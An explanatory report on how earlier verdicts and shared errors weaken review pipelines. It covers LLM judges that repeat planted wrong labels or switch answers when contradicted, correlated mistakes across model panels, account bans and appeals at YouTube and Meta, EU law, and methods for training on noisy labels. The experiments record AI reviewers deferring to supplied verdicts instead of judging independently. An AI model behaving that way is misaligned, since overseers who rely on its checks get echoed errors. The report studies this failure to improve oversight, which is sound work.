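| GPT-4.1's judgment | Earlier label hidden | Wrong earlier label shown |
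| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected Llama's mistake (222 messages) | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Repeated Llama's mistake (same 222) | 65.8% | 81.5% |
| Gave the right label (other 219) | 76.3% | 68.5% |

Seeing a wrong label therefore halved the number of corrections. It also led GPT-4.1 to switch to the planted label on 17 (10%) of the 167 second-group messages it had judged correctly on its own.

The hidden-label column is just as worrying, because GPT-4.1 repeated about two-thirds of Llama's mistakes without seeing Llama's answers. Its blind judgments were right on 215 of the 441 messages, slightly fewer than Llama's 219, so it would have been a poor reviewer even without anchoring.

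The experiment never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label. Correct labels might have helped with the 52 messages it misjudged in the second group, so showing earlier labels could improve overall accuracy if most of them are right. GPT-4.1's agreement with a label it had seen would still be weaker evidence than an independent judgment.

Warning GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier information worked only partly. With this warning, its accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not it saw a planted label. But on the 222 messages that Llama had got wrong, corrections still fell from 29.7% to 22.5%, and in a separate test with numerical scores the warning did not reduce the effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help either.

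Models can also abandon a good answer too easily. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then asked it to choose again, usually with advice supposedly from another model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, showing that answer made no significant difference (33.2% against 31.3%).

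Contradiction had a much stronger effect. When Gemma could not see its own answer and the advice opposed it, Gemma switched 85% of the time. The prompt included the adviser's accuracy. Even when that was 50%, which is chance on a two-way question, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its own initial confidence was above about 77%.

A model that rechecks its own flag may be biased toward keeping it, and a model that reads another reviewer's objection may be biased toward accepting it. The results depend on the wording and the task. An earlier score of unstated origin swayed most of the judges in Kapetanovic's experiment, whereas another model's answer did not anchor Gemma. All of these models are older than today's best, which may behave differently, so before relying on a model to review flags, a company should run it on the same cases with and without the earlier verdict.

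### Models that make the same mistakes

Hiding the earlier verdict can't make two models independent if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

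Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on more wrong answers. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies. So although better models are wrong less often, a company can't count on newer models to make more independent mistakes. Shared training data is a likely cause, because developers draw on much of the same public text and sometimes train one model on another's labels, but Kim and colleagues did not measure its effect.

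This makes a panel's unanimous verdict weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of 1,000 items, according to the majority of 100 human annotators. By the formula for correlated reports that Shao and colleagues cite, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

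All nine panel members were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Some of these sentences were ambiguous, and the human majority can be wrong. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member did better than the panel.

Specialist questions can make this worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting provided no way to tell which one.

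Anchoring can also be stronger when two systems share the same errors. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model adopts another system's wrong answers more often when they match mistakes it already tends to make. A reviewing model is then most easily swayed by the wrong verdicts that a company most needs it to catch.

### From a flag to a training label

Suppose an AI assistant sends 100,000 replies to customers, 1% of which break a rule. A second system, with the same error rates as the benefits detector in the opening example, flags 800 bad replies and 1,980 good ones. A third model reviews the flags. The company labels every confirmed flag "violation" and trains the next flagging model on these labels.

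| Reviewing model | Bad replies confirmed | Good replies confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes independent errors | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| Shares errors, flag hidden | 800 | 1,302 | 38% |
| Shares errors, flag shown | 800 | 1,614 | 33% |

The first row is the independent check from the opening example. In the other two, the reviewer repeats mistakes at the rates at which GPT-4.1 repeated Llama's, and we make the generous assumption that it confirms every correct flag. A real pipeline would have different numbers, but in this example, hiding the flag helps much less than finding a reviewer that makes different mistakes.

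The next flagging model would learn from more than a thousand wrong labels, each apparently confirmed by two systems. If the company also retrains the reviewing model on them, the two models will probably become more alike and agree more often, which the company may take as a sign of progress.

### Hiding the verdict or asking for a judgment first

A company that leaves an earlier verdict out of a language model's prompt may still expose the model to it through copies elsewhere. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an attempt at blind review in which the prompt left out every earlier verdict and figure but directed the reviewing model to two files that contained the figures. One was the claims ledger entry for the result under review. The model reported six substantive problems that six earlier reviews had missed, but this is weak evidence about the value of blinding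 because it comes from one uncontrolled case in which the figures leaked.

Blind review can tire people. One of the ad reviewers in Agarwaal's study checked the same 60 ads with and without the AI's findings. Without them, the reviewer's median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes in the first third to 1.5 in the last, and the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% to 12%. With the findings, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. This was only one person, but it suggests that blind reviewers need short sessions.

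Another option is to show reviewers the customer's question, the assistant's reply and the rule, but not the flag or its score. None of these experiments tests this with people, though the hotline study suggests that access to the full record helps. A highlighted passage is riskier, because it shows the reviewer where the first system found fault and may leave out whatever would clear the reply. Even without highlighting, a reviewer who knows that every case in the queue was flagged can guess the verdict. Mixing in unflagged replies would prevent this and reveal some violations that the first system missed.

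A reviewer can also record a judgment before seeing the flag. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people interpreted medical images first and then saw an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. By these figures, showing the AI's opinion improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, so it would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to help them. The benefits detector's flags are right 29% of the time, so flags that reliable would slightly improve the average participant's accuracy but reduce a student's.

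Reviewers also do better when they know how far to trust a particular verdict. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the opinions of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. The trial doesn't show how much each addition helped, and the ratings would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

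The company should keep both the first judgment and the revised one. The first is better evidence of whether the flag was right, though the revised one may be the better basis for deciding what to do about the reply. If the reviewer is a language model, the company should store its first answer outside the prompt, because Gemma was less likely to change an answer that was visible. If the first answer conflicts with the flag, a person can decide.

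The training data should also record whether the reviewer behind each label had seen the earlier verdict. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, counts a doctor's answer as a "measurement" if the doctor could not see the machine's verdict, and as an "endorsement" if the doctor saw it and did not object.

A company that can't afford blind review of every flag can still check a random sample this way. Blind reviews in the ad study took a median of 2.9 minutes. At that pace, one person could check 300 confirmed flags in about 15 hours. That would be enough to estimate the flags' precision to within about six percentage points, not counting errors the reviewer makes.

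## Account bans and appeals at YouTube, Meta and under EU law

When a reviewer wrongly confirms a flag, the user may lose more than a single post. Many platforms also record a *strike*, a violation that counts towards later penalties, and ban people who collect too many. They then look for other accounts belonging to the same person and ban those too. If they pick the wrong account, its owner is banned because of a decision about somebody else.

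### How strikes add up

At Meta, a first strike usually brings a warning, and later ones bring restrictions and eventually a permanent ban, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board's first ruling on a banned account. Severe violations count towards a separate threshold. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta doesn't issue them for most violations in posts more than 90 days old.

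Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasingly long periods, but Instagram only blocks them from broadcasting live before it bans them permanently. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. Meta says on one page that a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but on another it says ten strikes.

Requiring several strikes before a ban protects people against occasional mistakes. Suppose ten strikes lead to a ban and 9% of strikes are wrong, the error rate implied by Meta's precision figure for Facebook removals. Someone who reaches ten has a 61% chance of having at least one wrong strike, but most such people would soon have reached ten without the wrong strikes. A person who never broke a rule would be banned only after receiving ten wrong strikes in a year.

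This protection fails if the same mistake keeps happening. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), from an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions, describes a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed one picture even though the nipples were blurred in line with Meta's rules. Software that misclassifies one of these pictures will probably misclassify the next, so the photographer could get repeated strikes while following the rules.

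Meta bans some accounts before they reach its strike limit. A single violation is enough if it is serious enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation content. In a case the Oversight Board reviewed, Meta banned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers over two posts that put a bullseye on a journalist's face. The account was close to the limit, and Meta cited the earlier strikes as a further reason. The Board agreed with the ban.

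Meta also disabled the user's other accounts, two of which had targeted the same journalist. YouTube has an especially broad rule on linked accounts. Its *Channel or account terminations* page forbids the owner of a terminated channel from using, possessing or creating any other channel, including channels they acquire later and channels in which they repeatedly or prominently appear. Without such a rule, a banned scammer could continue from another channel the same day.

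The rule against evading bans can also make a wrongful ban look justified. Someone who opens a new channel after a wrongful ban has broken that rule, and a reviewer will correctly confirm the violation. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had disabled their new accounts for this reason.

### Enderman and the Japanese channel

In early November 2025, YouTube terminated Andrew, the second channel of Enderman, a YouTuber who experiments with Windows. PiunikaWeb (2025) quotes the e-mail in which YouTube said Andrew was linked to a channel it had terminated over copyright strikes. Enderman said he had nothing to do with that channel, which was Japanese. He also lost his main channel, which had more than 350,000 subscribers. SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned* reports that YouTube banned other creators over a supposed link to the same Japanese channel, including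 Scrachit Gaming, which had about 402,000 subscribers.

The Japanese channel may have deserved its strikes, but it was wrongly linked to Enderman's channel Andrew, so the strikes carried over to Andrew. They then apparently carried over to his main channel because he owned that too. A reviewer who checked only whether Enderman owned Andrew would have missed the false link between Andrew and the Japanese channel.

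A platform can also link accounts correctly but act on a false accusation. In 2025 Meta took down the accounts of a children's gym in Santa Barbara, along with the owner's personal account and one for his dog. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* reports that the accounts were restored after the station got involved.

Finding linked accounts requires extremely accurate software. Suppose the software compares a terminated channel with 50 million others, one of which has the same owner. If it always finds that channel but mistakes a stranger's channel for the owner's once in every 50 million comparisons, it will link one stranger's channel, on average, for each terminated channel, so half its links will be wrong. Real software presumably narrows the search first, but outsiders can't estimate its error rate because YouTube doesn't make clear how it decides that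 two channels are linked.

YouTube restored both channels, Scrachit Gaming on the day its owner complained on X. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* describes other creators who lost channels for alleged spam and said YouTube rejected their appeals within hours or minutes, using generic wording. Some got their channels back only after their posts on X attracted attention, which creators with few followers can't count on.

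YouTube denied that automation had decided the terminations. According to PPC Land, it said on 13 November that its staff had spent a week reviewing hundreds of social media posts and the channels concerned, had found no bugs and had upheld the vast majority of the terminations. Creator Handbook quotes YouTube as saying it overturned "only a handful of nuanced cases". Many of the channels had uploaded videos in bulk to gain views, or had copied other people's videos with minimal edits.

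The review is good evidence that many of the loudest complaints came from people who had broken the spam rules, but weaker evidence about mistaken links. YouTube had restored some of the affected channels around the start of the review, so they may not be among the handful. The reviewers also worked for YouTube and presumably knew that it had already terminated the channels.

YouTube said it uses both automation and people to detect related channels, so a person may have approved the link to the Japanese channel. But that review would be a weak safeguard if the person saw only that the software had found a link.

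YouTube terminated 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook, and gave no figure for how many it later restored. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 12,000 channels terminated by mistake.

### Meta hands more decisions to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over much of its enforcement during the next few years, wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods, and that the company would rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), heise online's summary of a *Financial Times* report. Meta reportedly expected them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

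Sources disagree about who decides appeals at Meta. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* that Meta announced AI would handle them, but Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be partly true if software prepares the appeal and a person approves the result. Meta does not say how much of the evidence the person making the decision examines.

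Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. According to Notebookcheck, Meta never told her which post was the problem, so she could not respond to a specific accusation.

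Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Constantin reports that she sent identity documents, complained to the FTC and messaged Meta's staff on LinkedIn, all without success. Meta acted only after the *New York Times* asked about her case.

Human review doesn't always help either. Slashdot quotes a BBC report from August 2025 about a man who was banned from Instagram and whose ban was upheld, apparently after a human moderator reviewed it. Instagram later restored his account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, he was banned again, this time from both Instagram and Facebook. He got the Facebook account back two days later. The report doesn't explain the second ban, but Meta may have lifted the first one without removing the recorded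 violation that led to it.

Meta says in its defence that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The five accounts the *New York Times* asked about provide little evidence about the new AI because, as Meta also pointed out, older tools had banned all of them.

If Meta's figures are right, the AI is a modest improvement on human reviewers. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 910 correctly and 90 by mistake. On the most natural reading of Meta's figures, the AI would remove 1,001 correctly and 78 by mistake, so the share of removals that are correct would rise from 91% to about 93%. The figures are averages, so results may be worse for some languages or rules. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI has trouble with nuance, especially outside English (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

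Meta's published precision is consistent with its tests. It was more than 87% on Instagram in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and about 92% by mid-2026. But this figure covers pieces of content, so Meta could become more accurate about posts without becoming more accurate about whom to ban.

### The Oversight Board's view of account bans

The Oversight Board upheld the ban on the user who had threatened the journalist, but said it was not endorsing Meta's approach to bans in general. It found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding when a safety threat justifies a permanent ban, and no intermediate penalty for cases with mitigating factors. Meta had also acted too slowly, and the journalist got the threats reviewed only because she knew people at the company. Faster action might have given the user more chances to change his behaviour.

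More than 750 public comments met the Oversight Board's conditions. Many came from people who said they didn't understand why Meta had banned them, or that it had rejected their appeals within moments. One comment in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* describes an account that Meta suspended and restored several times before imposing a "final" ban. Nobody has verified these stories, and people with a grievance are more likely to write in. But if the last one is true, the earlier reversals should have made Meta doubt the next accusation.

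The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". The second result only repeats the first, so it adds no evidence that the ban was right.

The ruling was a pilot, so it contains principles but no formal recommendations. The Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, and platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each system.

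### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024, already makes some of these ideas legal duties. Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account over what the user posted. The platform must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how the user can challenge the decision. The reasons must be specific enough for the user to mount that challenge. A notice like Hanson's, which named a policy but no post, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

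Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not automate them entirely. Software can still do most of the assessment, and the article does not say how long a person must spend on a case. A reviewer who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour might therefore satisfy its wording while contributing very little to the decisions.

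Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if it loses. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them, and users can also go to court.

Articles 17 and 20 cover penalties imposed because of information that users provided, so they do not clearly cover bans for a supposed link to another account. A platform might argue that both articles exclude someone in Enderman's position, who had posted nothing wrong. A regulator would have good reason to reject that argument, because it would leave the least culpable users with the weakest rights. Some platforms have disputed the law's scope, telling Appeals Centre Europe that bans for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, but the centre says this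 is incorrect.

### A year of cases at Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided more than 10,200 of them, taking 65 days on average.

In most cases the centre never saw the disputed content. If a platform does not send it within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, which it did in 7,378 cases. In the other 2,907 cases, its staff reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting the default decisions as findings of error would raise that rate to 88%.

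| Type of dispute | Reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left online | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

(The first two figures for default decisions are estimates based on the centre's totals.)

We can conclude very little from the row for suspended accounts, because Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about accounts. The share of all account disputes in which platforms were wrong could be anywhere from about 1%, if they were right in every case they did not document, to 98%, if they were wrong in every such case. The 35% could be too high or too low, because platforms may have sent the cases they were surest of, or the ones they could find.

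The centre does not accept disputes about copyright, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, which excludes many of the bans described above. Enderman inherited copyright strikes, and Rodney's case involved both hackers and an accusation of child exploitation. A person whose account is wrongly linked to another may therefore be unable to appeal to the centre because of what the other account was accused of.

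Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the platform will restore the account. According to Search Engine Journal, the creator of a YouTube channel about electric cars wrote on Reddit that a certified EU body had found the channel's termination "was not rightful". As of the creator's latest update, YouTube had not acted on the decision. By contrast, TikTok told Appeals Centre Europe that it had carried out a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. The centre had recommended restoring the post and removing the strike, which could otherwise have contributed to another ban.

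### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The 59% comes only from disputes that someone brought to the centre, usually because they thought they had a good case. Some of these cases also came from organisations that look for hate speech the platforms have missed. The figure therefore doesn't show that platforms get most decisions wrong.

A low overturn rate is no easier to interpret. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 9,000 of the removals are mistakes. In each row below, users appeal 10% of the mistaken removals. The rows differ only in how many of the correct removals users appeal and how accurate the reviewers are.

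| Situation | Valid appeals | Unfounded appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate reviewers, 1% of the others appeal | 900 | 910 | 900 | 50% |
| Accurate reviewers, 5% of the others appeal | 900 | 4,550 | 900 | 17% |
| Reviewers reject four in five valid appeals, 1% of the others appeal | 900 | 910 | 180 | 10% |

The true error rate is 9% throughout, and the worst reviewers' overturn rate comes closest to it only by coincidence. A platform could also lower its overturn rate in a way that helps users, by making appeals easier, or at their expense, by rejecting more appeals. YouTube's statement that only a small percentage of its decisions are reversed is consistent with either explanation.

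To measure its error rate, a platform has to check a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed. Meta does something like this for removed content. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for banned accounts. Such a figure would have to cover errors in both the original violations and the links between accounts.

Overturn rates are still useful for finding particular mistakes. If several unconnected users win appeals over links to the same Japanese channel, the platform should check every other link to that channel, much as Meta's circuit breaker does for pictures. Reviewers who each see only one appeal might not notice the pattern.

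### Evidence and the power to reverse the source

YouTube told Enderman in its notice that it had linked his channel to another one, which gave him something to contest. This detail also helped the affected creators discover that they faced the same accusation. A good notice would say which other account the platform thinks the user owns and what kind of evidence connects the two accounts, such as a shared phone number or payment account.

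Platforms can reasonably object to disclosing how they find linked accounts, because the details would help scammers avoid detection and could expose private information about the other account's owner. A platform could tell the user what type of evidence it has and show the rest only to an outside reviewer. The EU's top court took a similar approach to trade secrets in credit scoring.

The reviewer then has to decide whether the first account broke the rules and whether the same person controls the second. If she can only check that the record shows a link to a terminated channel, she'll reject every appeal like Enderman's, just as a lender can confirm a disputed debt by rereading its own records. She needs the power to delete the link. She also needs to be able to reopen the original decision if it looks wrong, because a stranger can't appeal the Japanese channel's strikes and its owner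 may never do so.

YouTube reviews only one appeal per termination. This saves work, but it gives users no way to correct a reviewer's mistake or present evidence that emerges later. A better rule would allow a second appeal if the user has new evidence or if someone else has won an appeal against the same source.

### Deadlines and penalties on hold

Appeals Centre Europe's average of 65 days is within the legal limit but long for someone who earns a living from an account. Deadlines help only if there is a consequence when a platform misses one. A default decision is meant to be that consequence, but it isn't binding, so the account can stay banned after the user has formally won.

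One alternative is to delay the penalty. Since July 2024, YouTube has given some creators seven days to appeal before it suspends them from its revenue-sharing programme, according to PPC Land. It could give the same notice to channels that have broken no rule themselves and face termination only because they are linked to another channel.

Whether to delay a ban depends on how sure the platform is and how much harm a mistake would do either way. If 90% of a type of ban are correct, delaying them all is worthwhile only if a day's ban harms an innocent user more than nine times as much as a guilty user's extra day on the platform harms everyone else. That is rarely true of bans for threatening journalists or running scams. If a ban is based on a link that is right only half the time, the harm to the innocent user only has to be slightly greater than the harm to everyone else.

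Platforms also have options between full access and a ban. The Oversight Board suggested making an account read-only for a fixed period. A platform could leave a linked channel's old videos online, block new uploads and hold its earnings until someone has checked the link. This would stop most scammers from using a spare channel, and an innocent creator would lose a few days' work.

Reviewing appeals takes staff time, and people who deserved their bans appeal too. If the owners of 1% of the 12 million channels YouTube terminated in 2025 had appealed, and each review took 15 minutes, about 17 full-time reviewers could have handled them. If spammers had used software to appeal half of the terminations, YouTube would have needed more than 800. Each unfounded appeal also makes people with valid appeals wait longer.

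The DSA lets platforms temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones, after a warning. This is sensible as long as the platform judges the complaints themselves. If it counts every rejected appeal as unfounded, a user whose appeals it wrongly rejected several times would temporarily lose the right to complain because of the platform's own mistakes. Platforms could also review the riskiest decisions first, such as bans for a single violation or for a link to another banned account, instead of those that get the most attention on X.

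### Correcting every copy

After a successful appeal, the platform has to restore the account, delete the strike and recalculate every penalty that depended on it. If a user was banned for reaching a limit of ten strikes and later wins an appeal against the third, nine remain and the ban should end automatically. The platform should also restore any linked accounts and cancel violations for opening a new account during the wrongful ban.

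It should also record that two accounts belong to different people, or the software may find the same similarities the following week and link them again. This record would work like the bank of harmless pictures that Meta tells its software to ignore.

When software removes a new upload of a video that YouTube has already removed, YouTube gives the new upload the same removal reason as the original where it can. If a reviewer later clears the original, YouTube needs to find every removal based on the original decision.

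Platforms can correct some mistakes without an appeal. Meta says a bug more than doubled its false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. If Meta recorded which version of its software made each decision, it could recheck all the affected posts and strikes at once. Meta also says it audits accounts banned under its dangerous organisations policy, partly to make sure it isn't still enforcing rules that no longer exist.

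Copies held by other organisations are harder to correct or erase, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) helps. Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data at someone's request must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The person can also ask who those recipients are. Under Article 18, someone who disputes the accuracy of a record can require the organisation to restrict use of the record while checking it, with exceptions such as protecting another person's rights.

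These duties depend on good records. The Dutch tax authority couldn't have notified everyone who received data from its fraud register, because it had not logged the exports. Article 19 also only requires the organisation that shared the data to tell the recipient. A bank that has already refused someone a loan because of a fraud marker must keep its own data accurate, but the article doesn't require it to reconsider the refusal.

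A model trained on the wrong verdict is even harder to correct, because changing the stored label does not change what the model has learned. Meta reportedly trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. In the third row of the table above, reviewers reject 720 valid appeals and 910 unfounded ones, so 44% of the violations "confirmed on appeal" are mistakes, compared with only 8% of removals that nobody appealed. A developer who trusted the confirmed labels more because someone had considered each case at least twice would be giving more weight to the least accurate labels.

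## Training a model to treat inherited labels as uncertain

A benefits office can limit the harm that wrong fraud flags do to its models by recording how uncertain each flag is and training the models to allow for that uncertainty. It will still need some labels it has good reason to trust, because it can't tell from the old flags alone how many are wrong.

### What to record

The detector in the opening example flagged 2,780 of 100,000 claims, of which only 800 were fraudulent. If the office stores each flag as "fraud", it throws away most of what a later user needs to know. A better record might look like this:

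| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | Flagged by software, not yet investigated |
| Probability of fraud | 29% |
| Detector's error rates | Flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 2% of honest ones |
| Source | Detector version 3, 4 March 2026 |
| Evidence | Declared income differs from the employer's figure |
| Appeal | Received 20 March, no decision yet |
| Expiry | 4 March 2027, unless an investigator confirms the flag |
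| Used in | Risk score of 9 March, training set 12 |

The record needs the error rates because the 29% figure holds only where 1% of claims are fraudulent, so an office with a different base rate has to recalculate it. The source lets a later reader check whether two records came from the same detector. While an appeal is pending, the flag can still send the claim to an investigator, but it should not be used in other scores or in training. The expiry date removes flags that everyone has forgotten. Without an expiry date, names can stay on a list for years, as they did on the Dutch benefits department's watch list.

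The "used in" field lets the office trace the effects of a reversal. If the claimant wins the appeal, software can recompute the risk score of 9 March without the flag and reopen any decision that depended on it. It can then correct the label in training set 12 and mark every model trained on that set as out of date.

Retraining after every reversal is rarely worthwhile, because one label in 100,000 hardly changes a model. But the office should look at why the flag was wrong. If version 3 of the detector misclassified part-time wages as undeclared income, the office can use the source and evidence fields to find the other flags with the same fault, including those nobody appealed. A model can learn a mistake that a few hundred labels share, so in that case the office should retrain promptly.

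### Correcting for known error rates

An office that knows how often its detector errs can estimate the true amount of fraud without knowing which flags are wrong. It sees that the detector flagged 2.78% of claims, a mixture of correct and false flags:

0.8 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.78%

To work backwards, it subtracts the 2% that the detector would flag if every claim were honest. It then divides by 0.78, the difference between the two error-rate figures of 0.80 and 0.02:

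(2.78% − 2%) / 0.78 = 1%

The estimated fraud rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the office underestimated the false-positive rate by one percentage point, putting it at 1%, it would calculate a fraud rate of 1.78% / 0.79, or about 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. A ten-point error in the share of fraud caught, 70% instead of 80%, would matter much less and give about 1.15%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error in the rate for honest claims affects far more claims.

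*Loss correction* applies the same reasoning during training. It starts from a *noise matrix*, which lists how often each true class receives each label:

| Truth | Labelled "fraud" | Labelled "not fraud" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Honest | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Training reduces a model's *loss*, a number that grows as its predictions get further from the labels. Ordinary training on these labels would therefore teach the model to predict flags. With loss correction, the model gives a probability of fraud, *p*, and the software converts it into the probability that the detector would flag such a claim, 0.02 + 0.78*p*, before comparing it with the label. If the detector flagged 41% of a certain kind of claim, the loss is lowest when *p* is 50%. If it flagged only 2%, the model learns to predict a 0% probability of fraud for that kind of claim.

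This works only if the matrix fits every kind of claim. Suppose half of the 100,000 claims come from native Dutch speakers and half from other people, and 1% of each group's claims are fraudulent. The detector catches 80% of the fraud in both groups but wrongly flags 1% of honest claims from native speakers and 3% of honest claims from the other group. The average false positive rate is still 2%, so the office uses the same matrix as before.

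| | Native speakers | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True fraud rate | 1% | 1% |
| Flagged | 1.79% | 3.77% |
| Estimate after correction | −0.3% | 2.3% |

The two estimates average out to the correct 1%, so the office can't detect the problem from the total. But the correction has made the comparison between the groups worse, because the others seemed about twice as likely to commit fraud before it and now seem to commit all of the fraud.

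In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) used a bank's account-opening data to test how uneven label errors affect fraud-detection models. They divided the applicants into two groups at random, then relabelled enough honest applicants in one group as fraudsters to double its apparent fraud rate. Models trained on these labels wrongly flagged honest people in that group more often, although the groups did not really differ. When the researchers instead hid some of the fraud in a group that had twice as much of it, the models' error rates for the two groups became more equal, so wrong labels can also make a model look fairer.

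The office could estimate a separate matrix for each group if it had enough trusted labels from each. But error rates also vary within groups. A Dutch official who rejected a claim over one missing receipt was more likely to be wrong about a family with many receipts to collect, whatever language the family spoke.

### Searching for wrong labels

*Confident learning* tries to find the individual mistakes. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, brought together several older ideas in a method that became widely used. The office would apply it like this:

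1. Split the claims into parts and train a model on all but one of them. The model then scores the part it has not seen. Repeat until every claim has a score.
2. Calculate the average probability of "honest" that the models give to claims labelled "not fraud", say 95%. This becomes the threshold for honest claims. Do the same for fraud.
3. Find the claims labelled "fraud" whose probability of being honest is above 95%, and count them as likely mistakes. Look for missed fraud in the same way.
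4. Scale up the counts to estimate a noise matrix, remove the likely mistakes and train a new model on the rest.

The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This was true by design in the 2019 experiments in which Northcutt and his co-authors took a collection of small photos in ten categories and switched 40% of the labels at random, with some switches more likely than others. A model trained on the faulty labels got about 60% of new photos right, while one trained after confident learning had removed the suspected errors got about 87%. The researchers also searched ImageNet, a much larger collection, without adding any errors. People checked 500 of the suspected mistakes and confirmed a problem with 58%, such as a wrong label or a photo that fitted several categories.

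A newer test shows that real mistakes can be much harder to find. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to test document-sorting software. They found that 11.8% of the labels in the test portion were wrong or doubtful. When they tried confident learning with eleven models, it estimated the share at 2% to 6%. It found only 10–23% of the bad labels, and the fewest with the most accurate model.

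Many of the errors followed a pattern. For example, the reviewers moved 3,253 documents from "letter" to "memo". A model trained on thousands of memos labelled as letters can learn to label such memos as letters with high confidence. The mistakes in inherited verdicts often follow a pattern too. If the fraud detector flags part-time workers because it misreads their wages, a model trained on its flags will confidently repeat the error.

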